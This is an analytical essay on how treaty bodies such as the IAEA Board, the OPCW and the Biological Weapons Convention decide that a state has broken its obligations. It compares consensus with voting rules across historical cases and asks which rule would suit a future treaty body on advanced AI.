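# Consensus or Voting: How Treaty Bodies Decide That a State Has Broken a Treaty, and Which Rule Would Suit AI

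## How a treaty body decides that a state has broken its obligations

Arms control treaties oblige states to give up certain weapons or activities, and several set up an organisation, called a treaty body, to check that members comply. A treaty body typically has a technical staff (the secretariat, which includes any inspectors), a conference of all member states, and a smaller council of states, here called the executive organ, that runs the organisation between conferences. When the secretariat finds signs of a violation in nuclear or chemical arms control, the governments in the executive organ decide whether the state has broken the treaty. A formal decision that it has is called a finding of noncompliance. The governments decide under a rule such as consensus, a simple majority or a two-thirds majority, and the choice of rule can determine whether the same governments, looking at the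 same evidence, reach a finding.

### From evidence to consequence

The steps differ little from treaty to treaty. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes the standard version. An impartial technical body monitors the members and reports any problem it discovers to a governing body of states, which decides whether noncompliance has occurred. If the case warrants it, the governing body then acts, often by reporting the matter to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

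The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under Article XII.C of its Statute, inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to remedy whatever noncompliance "it finds to have occurred" and reports the matter to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

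In practice, the process is slower and leaves more room for judgment at every stage. Inspectors first try to resolve an anomaly on the spot, and their department writes to the state. The Director General may call in the state's ambassador before telling the Board. Findlay recounts an early dispute over North Korea, where the gap between the nuclear material it had declared and what inspectors first found was 60 grams, below the agency's 100-gram technical threshold for a "discrepancy". One inspector, Olli Heinonen, wanted to alert the Director General anyway, because he strongly suspected that North Korea held more undeclared material and because it had been less than forthcoming. The staff argued at length before alerting the Director General.

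The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) follows a similar path. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII*, the secretariat tells the 41-member Executive Council about doubts it could not resolve with the state concerned. The Council consults that state and can ask it to put things right by a set date. If that is not enough, the Council can take the matter to the conference of all members with recommendations, or in grave and urgent cases directly to the United Nations. The conference decides on penalties, and under *Article XII* it may suspend a state's rights and privileges or recommend collective measures against that state.

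The finding and the consequence are separate decisions, and a long time can pass between them. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, its first such finding against Iran in 20 years (Brezar and Liboreiro, 2025, *UN nuclear watchdog finds Iran in non-compliance with its obligations*). The Board did not pass the resolution sending the case to the Security Council until September 2026, according to *UN watchdog's board finds Iran in 'non-compliance' with its nuclear obligations* (Reuters, 2026). Article XII.C reads as though the report should follow automatically, but under the agreements that govern IAEA inspections in most states, the Board "may" make the report. Heavier penalties can also require more votes. A simple majority of the Board can make a finding, but suspending a persistent violator's membership rights takes two thirds of the votes cast in the agency's General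 Conference.

### Why states keep the finding for themselves

In practice the IAEA's Board decides whether a state is in noncompliance, although Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute gives inspectors the job of "determining whether there is compliance". Since 2003 the secretariat has not considered itself bound to use the term "non-compliance" in its reports. Findlay approves, arguing that the staff keep their reputation for neutrality if governments take responsibility for the verdict. Of the eight states that the secretariat had reported to it by 2015, the Board declared six in noncompliance and declined to do so for South Korea and Egypt.

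The treaties cover inspection in great detail but barely cover what happens after it. Findlay traces this to sovereignty. States dislike submitting to outside jurisdiction in any field, and especially in national security. Governments that help write a procedure for judging others know it may one day be used against them, and they worry about frivolous, malicious or retaliatory accusations.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention disagreed about who should judge compliance. Some insisted that each state must do so for itself, while others expected the Executive Council to do it, and the text remains vague on the point. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, infers the Council's power largely from its voting rule, because the drafters let it decide matters of substance by majority, which suits a body that must reach contested conclusions.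 The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 leaves the assessment to each state. It has no inspectorate, and each party has relied on its own resources to assess the others, as Filippa Lentzos explains in UNIDIR's *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019).

Self-protection is only part of the reason. The question also mixes law and politics with technical fact, so inspectors cannot simply test for "noncompliance". Trapp, who spent 13 years in the OPCW secretariat, describes the work as translating a legal and political question into technical ones, answering those with accepted scientific methods, and then using criteria that the parties also accept to apply the answers to the original question. A laboratory can establish that a sample contains a nerve agent, but deciding whether an incomplete declaration or a refused visit amounts to a breach depends on what the state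 promised.

Actual findings combine a factual claim with a legal one. A Board text from the IAEA (2026) recalls Iran's "many failures" to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and holds that these failures "constitute non-compliance". No agreed definition establishes when such failures amount to non-compliance. According to Findlay, the agency's own glossary defines noncompliance as a violation of a safeguards agreement (the contract under which the IAEA inspects a state), which is circular. The standard agreement also lets the Board act if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted material. This standard is much easier to meet than proof of diversion, and two governments can disagree about a case simply because they are applying different standards.

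Politics also affects the decision. Revill, Borrie and colleagues (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement*, a comparison of nuclear, chemical and biological treaties, write that judgments of noncompliance depend on the gravity of the case, the source and credibility of the allegation, the tools available to investigators, and the wider political context. Findlay argues more bluntly that the outcome depends partly on the balance of forces in the council at the time, whether some states are willing to press the case, and unrelated international quarrels. He regards this as inevitable and warns against trying to make the process automatic, since ambiguous cases need room for diplomacy. However, this flexibility means that an accused state can nearly always call the verdict political, and will sometimes be right.

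States can choose whether governments make the finding themselves. The World Trade Organization (WTO) gives the first judgment to a panel, normally of three people who serve as individuals. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, governments may not instruct the panelists, and citizens of the disputing states may not serve unless both sides agree. States have accepted this arrangement for tariffs and subsidies but refuse it for weapons, presumably because losing an arms control case may weaken their security, whereas losing a trade case costs them money.

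### The basic decision rules

In a hypothetical council of ten states, one member is accused of hiding a banned facility. Six members think the inspectors' report proves a breach. Two find it suggestive but would rather not take sides. The accused state denies everything, and one ally backs that state. If the members vote as they think, the count is six yes, two no and two abstentions. The comparison that follows keeps these opinions fixed and changes only the decision rule.

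*Unanimity* means that every state entitled to vote votes yes, so the finding fails. Some versions ignore abstentions, but the finding would still fail because of the two no votes.

*Consensus* means that a body adopts a decision without a vote because nobody formally objects. Under the WTO's definition, only an objection from a member present at the meeting counts. The finding fails here too, as soon as the accused state or its ally objects. Consensus is still easier to reach than unanimity because no state has to say yes, so the two hesitant states would not block the finding. If the accused and its ally could be persuaded not to object, the text would pass with six supporters out of ten.

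A *simple majority* of those present and voting means more yes votes than no votes, with abstentions left out. A finding would pass by six votes to two, but also by three to two with five states abstaining, which is a much weaker basis for condemning a state.

A *qualified majority* is any threshold above half, most often two thirds. The result can depend on whether the threshold applies to the members present and voting or to all members. Suppose a body has ten members, and six vote to find a breach, two vote against and two abstain. Two thirds of those present and voting requires six of the eight votes, so the finding passes. Two thirds of all members requires seven of ten, so the finding fails by one vote. Under this second rule, abstaining has the same effect as voting against, even if the two states wanted to stay out of the decision.

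Under *reverse consensus*, a finding stands unless every member agrees to reject it. In this case it stands because six members support it, though one would have been enough.

The rules also differ in their blocking minority, the smallest group of states that can stop a decision. If a council has *n* members and a decision needs *q* yes votes, *n* − *q* + 1 states can block it by not voting yes. In the ten-member council, the blocking minority is 10 − 7 + 1 = 4 states when a decision needs two thirds of all members, and one state under consensus.

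These differences can decide the outcome of real cases. In September 2026, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 in favour, three against and eight abstentions (Al-Monitor, 2026). The vote passed by a wide margin under the Board's simple majority rule, but it would have fallen one vote short if the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members.

### Two ways to be wrong

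A council can make two mistakes. It can condemn a state that complied (a false finding) or fail to condemn one that broke the treaty (a missed breach).

In the ten-state example, six votes are enough to find a breach by simple majority, but not by consensus or by two thirds of all members. If the hidden facility exists, the stricter rules miss a real breach. If the inspectors misread a legitimate plant and the same six states believed them, the simple majority produces a false finding. With the votes held fixed, raising the threshold can only reduce false findings and can only add missed breaches. How much of one error a council must accept to avoid the other depends on how closely votes follow the evidence. A simple majority gives the accused state no protection if six members would vote against it whatever the inspectors wrote, and consensus can never produce a finding against it if its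 ally would always object.

A false finding exposes a complying state to sanctions and gives every other member a reason to distrust the inspectors. Missed violations also do harm. Revill and colleagues observe that outright violations are rare but can weaken a whole treaty regime. A council that cannot name a violation will struggle to limit that damage. The chemical weapons negotiators seem to have feared deadlock more than false findings. Trapp cites a legal commentary which explains that the Executive Council can vote because suspected breaches need prompt decisions, and insisting on consensus could easily block them.

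A failed motion also does not clear the accused state, even if it did nothing wrong. In 1997 Cuba accused the United States of a biological attack on its potato crop, and the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention held a formal meeting on the charge. Lentzos records that many delegations were satisfied with the process, and that it reached no verdict.

### The formal rules in four treaties

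| Body | Rule for decisions on compliance | Legal basis | What it takes to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board of Governors (35 states) | Majority of those present and voting; two thirds of members form a quorum | Statute, Art. VI.E and XII.C | At least as many no votes as yes votes |
| OPCW Executive Council (41 states) | Two thirds of all members, so 28 yes votes | Chemical Weapons Convention, Art. VIII, paras. 29 and 36 | 14 states voting no, abstaining or staying away |
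| Biological Weapons Convention (no executive organ) | Consultation among the parties, by consensus in practice; then a complaint to the Security Council | Art. V and VI | One objection; in the Security Council, one veto |
| WTO Dispute Settlement Body (all members) | Reverse consensus for setting up panels and adopting their reports | Dispute Settlement Understanding, Art. 6.1 and 16.4 | Every member present must agree to reject |

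The table gives the formal rules, but practice differs from them. The OPCW describes its Council as generally guided by consensus, though the Council can decide by a two-thirds vote. The IAEA Board also prefers to avoid voting, a custom that diplomats call the "Spirit of Vienna".

The OPCW uses a different voting threshold at each step. A member can demand a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site in another member state. The visit goes ahead unless three quarters of the Council, 31 states, vote to stop it. So one state can start an investigation, but a finding on the results needs 28 votes. The conference of all members, which decides on penalties, must first seek consensus. If it finds none within 24 hours, it can decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting.

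The biological weapons row does not show how far custom departs from the written rule. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC)'s *Rules of Procedure of the Conference* allow the periodic review conferences to vote on matters of substance after a 48-hour delay. A decision needs two thirds of those present and voting, including a majority of the participating states. Yet the mandate in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) requires consensus in the current talks on strengthening the treaty. A consultative meeting that Russia requested in 2022 ended without consensus on its outcome (CBW Events, 2022), and the Security Council then rejected Russia's request for an investigation.

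Reverse consensus, which the chapter *Adoption and Implementation of Reports* calls "negative consensus", distinguishes the WTO's dispute system from that of its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. A panel report takes effect within 60 days of circulation unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it, and the winning side has no reason to join such a consensus.

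Governments now speak of agreed limits on advanced AI, but no treaty body yet exists to judge whether a state has broken them. Whoever designs one will have to choose a decision rule, and the existing models do not suit AI well. Few states host the developers or the computing power needed to build the most advanced systems, and the two that matter most, the United States and China, are both permanent members of the Security Council. The nuclear and chemical procedures end with a referral to that Council, where either state could veto any action. A finding of breach might therefore be the strongest measure a treaty body could ever adopt against either of them, which makes the rule for adopting it especially important.

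## Consensus and voting on the IAEA Board in Vienna

Findlay judged that by 2015 the IAEA had more experience with noncompliance than all other multilateral arms control bodies combined. Its Statute lets the Board of Governors decide by majority vote, but in the "Spirit of Vienna" members try to negotiate until nobody objects. They usually vote only when consensus is clearly out of reach.

### What the rules require

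Article VI.E of the IAEA Statute requires two thirds of the votes cast on only one question, the amount of the agency's budget. The Board decides other questions by a majority of those present and voting, and by the same majority it can add questions to the two-thirds category. The IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors* show that it has added a few, including the appointment of the Director General, the reopening of a settled proposal and changes to the rules. Findings of noncompliance are not among them, so they need only a simple majority.

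Consensus does not appear in the voting rules, and sponsors do not have to show that they tried to reach it. A government that wants a finding gives a draft to the Director General, who normally circulates it at least a day before the meeting. Governors vote by show of hands unless one asks for a roll call, in which case the record lists each state's vote. Meetings are private unless the Board decides otherwise, so the press has learned the most recent tallies from diplomats.

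Once the Board has adopted or rejected a proposal, it cannot reconsider that proposal for four months unless two thirds of those voting agree. Sponsors who lost a vote on a finding would have to wait or argue that a reworded text was a new proposal, so they have good reason to count their supporters before calling a vote.

The states with the largest nuclear industries are almost always on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the leading state from any region those ten leave out. The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. The five permanent members of the Security Council always have seats, but sponsors of a finding have to win the rest of their votes from a changing group of members.

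### From the first briefing to a vote

Negotiation starts before the Board has a text. In UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020), Olli Heinonen, a former head of the inspection department, explains that inspectors, lawyers and policy staff normally draft the Director General's report together. The secretariat can give governments a technical briefing before the formal debate. Findlay writes that these briefings sometimes dominate the proceedings, and that they let the Director General gauge whether the Board would accept a stronger conclusion.

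If the members agree, the Board can adopt a resolution without a vote, or the chair, a governor who holds the post for a year, can read out a summary on the Board's behalf. Such a summary can contain a finding of noncompliance. In June 1992 the chair, Manuel Mondino of Argentina, said that the Board had taken note of noncompliance by Romania's former regime and was satisfied that the new government had corrected it. The Board asked the Director General to tell the United Nations "for information purposes", a phrase that is not in the Statute.

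Contested resolutions take much more work. In March 2004 the Board was divided over Iran's undeclared nuclear activities. Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted strong condemnation, while France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the EU3), which usually wrote the first draft on Iran, preferred milder language. The United States and Iran each privately asked the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei, to help with the wording. The Board then adopted by consensus a text that contained no finding of non-compliance and, by ElBaradei's account, pleased both countries.

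Bargaining continues even when the sponsors expect a vote. In September 2005 the EU3 proposed to report Iran to the Security Council, but Russia and China objected. The EU3 dropped that proposal and kept the finding of non-compliance, which passed with only Venezuela voting against. A text in February 2006 restored the demand for a report, but its wording was roundabout and did not repeat the word "non-compliance". Findlay thinks this text was all that the Board's politics would allow.

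Accused states also canvass for votes. Iran International reported that before a vote in November 2024, Iran's foreign minister called his counterparts in Brazil, South Africa, Bangladesh, Algeria, Burkina Faso and Pakistan, all then on the Board, and urged them to block a Western draft.

### The record

The table gives the main decision on each of the eight states that the secretariat has reported to the Board, and the later votes on Iran. The results up to 2011 come from Findlay. The later ones come from UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying with nuclear safeguards*, Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025), a Newsday report (2026), and Murphy's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

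| State | Date | How the Board decided | Yes–no–abstain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Vote | 31–1–3 | Noncompliance, reported to the Security Council |
| Romania | June 1992 | Chair's statement | No vote | Noncompliance, reported for information |
| North Korea | April 1993 | Vote | 28–2–4 | Noncompliance, reported |
| Libya | 2004 | Resolution, apparently without a vote | No tally | Noncompliance, reported for information |
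| South Korea | November 2004 | Chair's summary | No vote | No finding |
| Egypt | 2005 | Chair's summary | No vote | No finding |
| Iran | September 2005 | Vote | 22–1–12 | Noncompliance, not yet reported |
| Iran | February 2006 | Vote | 27–3–5 | Reported |
| Syria | June 2011 | Vote | 17–6–11 | Noncompliance, reported |
| Iran | 12 June 2025 | Vote | 19–3–11 | Noncompliance, not yet reported |
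| Iran | 20 November 2025 | Vote | 19–3–12 | Demand for cooperation and information |
| Iran | June 2026 | Vote | 21–3–10 | Demand for access, regret that Iran had not remedied its noncompliance |
| Iran | 9 September 2026 | Vote | 23–3–8 | Reported |

Some tallies add up to fewer than 35 because a state was absent or could not vote. Mongolia missed the Syria vote, and one member could not vote in June 2026 because it was behind on its payments. The only vote against the Iraq finding came from Iraq, which was then on the Board. The table leaves out resolutions of 1994 and 2003 that extended the finding against North Korea. Libya's entry is partly inferred. Findlay's chart of votes on noncompliance has no bar for Libya, and Libya had disclosed its violations voluntarily, so the Board probably adopted the text on Libya by consensus.

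Sources disagree about the date of the latest finding against Iran. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives June 2026, but the resolutions indicate June 2025. The June 2026 resolution "deeply regrets" that Iran had failed to remedy its noncompliance over the previous 12 months, which implies an earlier finding. The September 2026 resolution refers back to the resolution of 12 June 2025, which Murphy identifies as the finding.

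### Has support for findings fallen?

Findlay's chart shows four Board votes, on Iraq in 1991, North Korea in 1993, Iran in 2005 and Syria in 2011. Support fell from 31 states to 28, then 22, then 17, which was less than half of the Board. Thirteen of the 17 states that voted against Syria had sponsored the resolution, so only four other states supported it. Findlay reads the decline as stark evidence that the Board was becoming more "politicized".

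The evidence is weaker than the chart suggests, because the chart leaves out the February 2006 vote. The Board then reported Iran to the Security Council by 27 votes to three, with five more yes votes than the finding had received less than five months earlier. Because reporting a state is the graver step, one would expect a steadily more divided Board to have been less willing to take it. Iran had begun removing the agency's seals from its enrichment equipment in January, which may have changed some members' minds.

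The four cases also differed in the strength of the evidence. By the time of the vote on Iraq, the country had lost a war and inspectors had found a weapons programme. In Syria's case, Israel had bombed the building in 2007 and Syria had cleared away the debris. The secretariat could say only that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. Former American and IAEA officials considered it new for the agency to base a finding on its best assessment, without definitive proof. Russia argued that a site that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. So a government could abstain in the 2011 vote for reasons that had little to do with loyalty to Syria.

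The recent votes reversed the decline. The finding of June 2025 drew 19 votes, two more than the finding against Syria and three fewer than the one against Iran in 2005. Support then rose to 21 in June 2026 and 23 in September. Changes in membership probably do not explain this rise, because Board terms run from one General Conference to the next, and the conference meets in September, normally after that month's Board meeting. The same 35 states would therefore have cast the last three votes in the table. Between November 2025 and September 2026, abstentions fell from 12 to eight, while Russia, China and Niger voted no each time. Iran was still refusing inspectors access to its bombed sites, and some governments may have lost patience.

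No text in the table drew more than three votes against, except the one on Syria. The main change since the 1990s is that more states abstain. There were three and four abstentions in the first two votes, and between eight and 12 in every vote since 2005 except that of February 2006. Support is lower than in the early 1990s, but it seems to have levelled off or partly recovered, although the set of votes is small.

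### How often the Board votes

Voting is the exception across the Board's business as a whole, which includes budgets, technical assistance and routine reports, and Findlay describes it as a last resort. Even in noncompliance cases, the Board has adopted many preliminary texts without a vote. Nobody opposed the February 1993 resolution that asked North Korea to admit inspectors to two suspect sites. The Board also acted without a vote in November 2002, when it warned North Korea that a secret enrichment programme would violate its agreement, and in August 2005, when it urged Iran to stop converting uranium.

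The Board voted in four of the eight noncompliance cases in the table, those of Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria. All four states contested the charge or obstructed the inspectors. The Board settled the other four cases without a vote, apparently including Libya's, and those states had all admitted undeclared work or were cooperating by the time it decided. It has never found a state in noncompliance by consensus over that state's objection. The two findings it made without a vote, on Romania and Libya, suited the governments concerned. Romania's new leaders had asked for the inspection themselves, and ElBaradei thought they wanted to discredit the former Communist president. Libya had announced that it was giving up its weapons programmes.

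The sample is small, but the pattern is unsurprising, because once a single state friendly to the accused objects, the sponsors must either call a vote or drop the finding.

Supporters of an accused state can use the vote too. In September 2014 Russia asked the Board to take Syria off its agenda. The motion failed because the states that had voted to report Syria in 2011 voted against it.

Because consensus is the custom, a vote also lets the losing side object to how the decision was made. After the vote of September 2026, Iran's mission in Vienna protested that the Board had adopted the resolution "nonconsensually". The complaint has no legal force because the rules do not require consensus, but the Board's members have long upheld consensus as a standard.

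### What consensus bought

Consensus has sometimes allowed problems to be corrected quietly. In September 1981, before any formal finding, the Director General told the Board that the agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and another in Pakistan, but he was careful not to allege a breach. Under political pressure, both governments agreed to extra safeguards, and nine months later he reported significant progress. The agency's annual report for 1982 described the problem without naming either country.

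The Board was similarly lenient with Libya. It found Libya in noncompliance but praised its cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only. Libya had feared that a member of the Council might treat an ordinary report as grounds for military action, because the United States and its allies had recently invaded Iraq. Other governments hoped that leniency toward Libya would encourage Iran to cooperate.

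In Iran's case, consensus gave both sides time, and both used it. The Board put off a finding through 2004 while the EU3 negotiated. Under the Paris Agreement of November 2004, Iran suspended enrichment and reprocessing on condition that the EU3 would not support sending the case to the Security Council. Inspectors made a restricted visit to the Parchin military site, and Iran acted as though a stricter inspection agreement were already in force. But Iran had resumed making and testing centrifuges after a critical Board resolution in June 2004, and the Paris Agreement collapsed the following year. By the time the Board made its finding in September 2005, intensive inspections had been going on for two and a half years.

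The EU3 could offer restraint in return for a suspension only because the rules allowed a majority to act without Iran's friends. If any member had been able to block a finding, Iran would have had little reason to accept the offer. Much of the apparent benefit of consensus in Vienna may therefore come from the possibility of a vote. Findlay recounts a smaller example from around 2008, when Egypt sent ElBaradei a hostile letter about uranium particles that inspectors had found. ElBaradei threatened to give the Board a detailed account of Egypt's failings, and Egypt sent a conciliatory letter within days.

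Consensus does not guarantee cooperation, however. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty about two weeks after a February 1993 Board resolution that nobody had opposed. Votes can also provoke retaliation. After the November 2025 resolution, Iran formally cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at its bombed sites, although Davenport notes that it had already called the agreement void and done nothing to carry it out.

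Some delays had causes other than consensus. The Board acted on Iraq within days of receiving the Director General's report. It took three years to act on Syria, which claimed that the building had been for making missiles. The main reason was that Syria refused to let inspectors return to the site or to give them the further information they asked for. The long delay over Iran, up to 2005, is the clearest case of governments postponing a finding for the sake of diplomacy.

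### South Korea and Egypt

The cases of the two states that escaped a finding show a drawback of the preference for agreement. In August 2004 South Korea told the agency that scientists at a state laboratory had used lasers in 2000 to produce about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium without declaring it. Inspectors then learned of undeclared uranium conversion in the 1980s, a chemical enrichment experiment between 1979 and 1981, and work on separating plutonium in the early 1980s. South Korea said the scientists had acted without the government's knowledge.

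The Director General reported "failures" that were "a matter of serious concern", but the Board adopted no resolution in November 2004. Its chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, said in summary that the Board shared the concern, that the quantities of nuclear material had not been significant and that there was no indication the experiments had continued. Australia defended the outcome by arguing that not every breach amounts to noncompliance. The experiments were small and brief, and there was no sign that they were part of a programme to produce weapons material.

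Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the inspection department at the time, considered South Korea clearly in noncompliance. He called the decision "an unfortunate precedent" and thought its motives were partly political. South Korea had refused to acknowledge the plutonium experiments in 1999 and had turned down requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. It was also an American ally and reportedly lobbied hard in Washington to avoid being grouped with North Korea and Iran. The US administration was divided, but its ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting to the Security Council.

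A comparison with Romania supports Goldschmidt. Romania's undeclared work had involved about 100 milligrams of plutonium, and the Board called it noncompliance. South Korea's experiments were more varied and more recent, and its government had at first resisted questions. The Romanian government, unlike South Korea's, welcomed the finding. A finding of noncompliance had also become more dangerous by 2004, because the dispute over Iran had made it likely to lead to the Security Council.

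Egypt's case followed within months. Inspectors noticed scientific publications describing nuclear work Egypt had never declared, including uranium conversion, the irradiation of uranium targets and preparations for reprocessing. The Director General reported "repeated failures", some of them 15 to 40 years old, and the Board's chair again summed up without a finding. According to Goldschmidt, the South Korean precedent influenced the Board, which did not want to treat Egypt like Iran. In its statement for 2008, the agency declared the original questions settled. By then inspectors had found particles of highly enriched uranium at an Egyptian research site, and Heinonen wrote in 2010 that the agency had still not resolved where they came from.

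It is hard to say how much of this was due to consensus. Any governor could have proposed a finding, and a simple majority would have been enough. But the United States opposed reporting South Korea, so such a motion might well have failed. The custom of consensus did spare governments from voting on the record about a friendly state, and it left no tally of how many thought a breach had occurred.

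Goldschmidt later proposed that the Board treat every special report on a state as a report of noncompliance unless it says otherwise. He also proposed that the Board adopt belated findings against both countries. Findlay doubts that anyone would want to reopen the cases. He suggests instead that the Board report every case of noncompliance to the Security Council, if only for information, even when the state has already corrected it.

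## Strict consensus in Geneva and the power of one state to block

At the IAEA in Vienna, diplomats look for consensus knowing that any governor can call for a vote. In Geneva, by contrast, one disarmament body has no voting rule, and several others have one but do not use it. A single government can therefore block a decision by objecting to it, and an accused state can block a finding of its own noncompliance.

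### A rule with no vote behind it

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states, negotiates arms control treaties but does not judge whether states comply with them. Under its rule 18, the Conference "shall conduct its work and adopt its decisions by consensus". This requirement dates from 1978, when the UN General Assembly called for a small negotiating forum that would decide by consensus. As UNIDIR's *The Conference on Disarmament* (2023) explains, the Assembly also left the Conference to adopt its own rules, so it had to adopt them by consensus. Because changing rule 18 also requires consensus, any state that benefits from the rule can block a change to it.

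The rule covers procedure as well as substance. Members need consensus to set up a negotiating committee and to give it a mandate, which they may have to adopt more than once. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records that they adopted the mandate for talks on a nuclear test ban in January 1994 and had to adopt it again in January 1996. A state that opposes a treaty can therefore prevent the talks from starting.

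The Conference has held no substantive negotiations for more than 25 years, according to *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026) by Ebo and Prizeman, two officials of the UN disarmament office. Its members disagree about what to negotiate first. Some want a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, while others want a treaty to abolish nuclear weapons or binding promises not to use them against states that have none. Ebo and Prizeman add that several states may share an objection but let one of them voice it, so the opposition looks smaller than it is. A recorded vote would make it harder for the others to conceal their opposition.

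### How the test-ban treaty got around India

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was the last treaty the Conference negotiated. The General Assembly had asked for a text that states could sign in the autumn of 1996, and the committee's Dutch chair, Jaap Ramaker, presented a final draft on 14 August. India rejected it. Six days later its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference that the draft did not fulfil the 1994 mandate.

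India had two main complaints. It wanted a commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons, which its UN ambassador called the only way to security (United Nations, *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). It also objected to Article XIV, under which the treaty would take effect only after all 44 listed states with nuclear reactors had ratified it. India was on the list and argued that the clause denied its right to decide freely whether to join.

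India's objection prevented the Conference from adopting the treaty. Members could not even agree to send the committee's report to the General Assembly. The talks ended on 22 August after two and a half years (RFE/RL, 1996).

Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which could decide by vote. In a letter of the same date, it asked the Assembly to meet in September to consider the treaty. The Assembly had already declared in December 1995 that it was ready to reopen the item before its next session. Australia attached the treaty to a draft resolution, which 127 states co-sponsored. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted the resolution by 158 votes to three, with five abstentions. India, Bhutan and Libya voted against.

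The states that won the vote were careful to limit its effect. Australia said the circumstances were exceptional and should not set a precedent. Russia wrote to the Assembly's president that the vote must not affect the Conference's rules, and many other states agreed. Although these states wanted this treaty, they presumably also wanted to keep their own power to block later ones.

The vote produced a treaty text but could not bring the treaty into force, because Article XIV gave India another way to block it. India never signed, several other states on the list have not ratified, and 30 years later the treaty has still not taken effect. A finding of noncompliance does not need the accused state's signature, so its sponsors would gain more by moving to a body that votes than the test ban's supporters did.

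### Two complaints about biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has no executive organ, so a party that suspects another of a breach can ask for a consultative meeting of all parties under Article V. The meeting must open within 60 days of the request (Zanders, 2022, *Treaties are like Roses*). The parties have held two such meetings, and both ended without a conclusion on the charge.

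Cuba requested the first consultation. It alleged that an American government aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages potatoes and other crops, while flying over the island in October 1996. The United States replied that the pilot had released smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner. The parties met in August 1997 under a British chair, Ian Soutar. In December, he reported that the technical complexity of the subject and the passage of time had made a definite conclusion impossible. According to Think Global Health, the consultation produced a procedural report and a substantive one, but the parties made only the procedural one public.

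Russia requested the second meeting in June 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It accused Ukraine and the United States of breaching the treaty through American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes the complaint as an escalation of a decade-old disinformation campaign.

Eighty-nine parties took part, and the main sessions ran in private from 5 to 9 September. Russia presented its case, Ukraine and the United States answered, and 42 parties made statements. No other state formally accused Ukraine or the United States. Eight gave Russia limited support, and more than five times as many backed the accused countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia’s alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*. Yet the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final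 report* (2022), which the parties adopted by consensus, records only that "No consensus was reached" on the outcome.

The states could have voted under the rules of the 2016 review conference, which the meeting had agreed at the start to apply. A motion rejecting Russia's charge would have needed two thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least 45 of the 89 participants. If states had voted as they spoke, it would have had at least 41 votes to nine, easily more than two thirds but possibly just short of the required 45. A motion finding the United States or Ukraine in breach would have failed by a wide margin.

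Consensus therefore mainly let the accuser prevent the other parties from rejecting the accusation, and was not what saved the accused states from a finding. Under strict consensus, a complying state that wants its name cleared cannot count on that if its accuser objects.

In October 2022 Russia took its complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, which no party had used before, according to the disarmament yearbook of the UN disarmament office (UNODA). Russia proposed a commission to investigate, and the Council rejected the proposal on 2 November. Only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The proposal needed nine yes votes, so it would have failed even if no state with a veto had opposed it, but the vote did put on record how little support Russia had. Lentzos, in *Biological weapon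 allegations*, writes that members did not find Russia's evidence convincing.

Neither complaint shows how the procedure would deal with a real violation. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for more than 15 years after the treaty took effect in 1975, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged it in 1992. The parties never made a finding against it. The lack of inspectors explains much of this failure. But even if the parties had had strong evidence, the Soviet Union could have blocked any consensus text in Geneva and vetoed any resolution in the Security Council.

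### The talks on a compliance mechanism

An earlier attempt to add verification to the convention ended in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol. The 2022 review conference restarted the effort when it agreed by consensus to create the working group that is now drafting recommendations. The group received 60 working days over four years.

The BWC Working Group's October 2025 draft would set up another group to design a compliance mechanism, rather than create one itself. The new group would study on-site and off-site checks, mandatory declarations, investigations of suspected violations and a possible new organisation. It would report to the review conference due in 2032, or to an earlier special conference. Delegations clearly agree that the 2027 review conference should set up this group, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but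 they dispute its scope. The United States wanted verification to focus on the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Others wanted it to cover more of the treaty, in some cases including the promise of scientific cooperation.

The draft contains no rule for deciding whether a state has broken the treaty, but it would slightly change the rules for the talks. Unlike the current group, its successor under the October 2025 text would need consensus only for its final report. It would follow the review conference rules for everything else, so it could in principle vote on intermediate questions, although one state could still block its recommendations.

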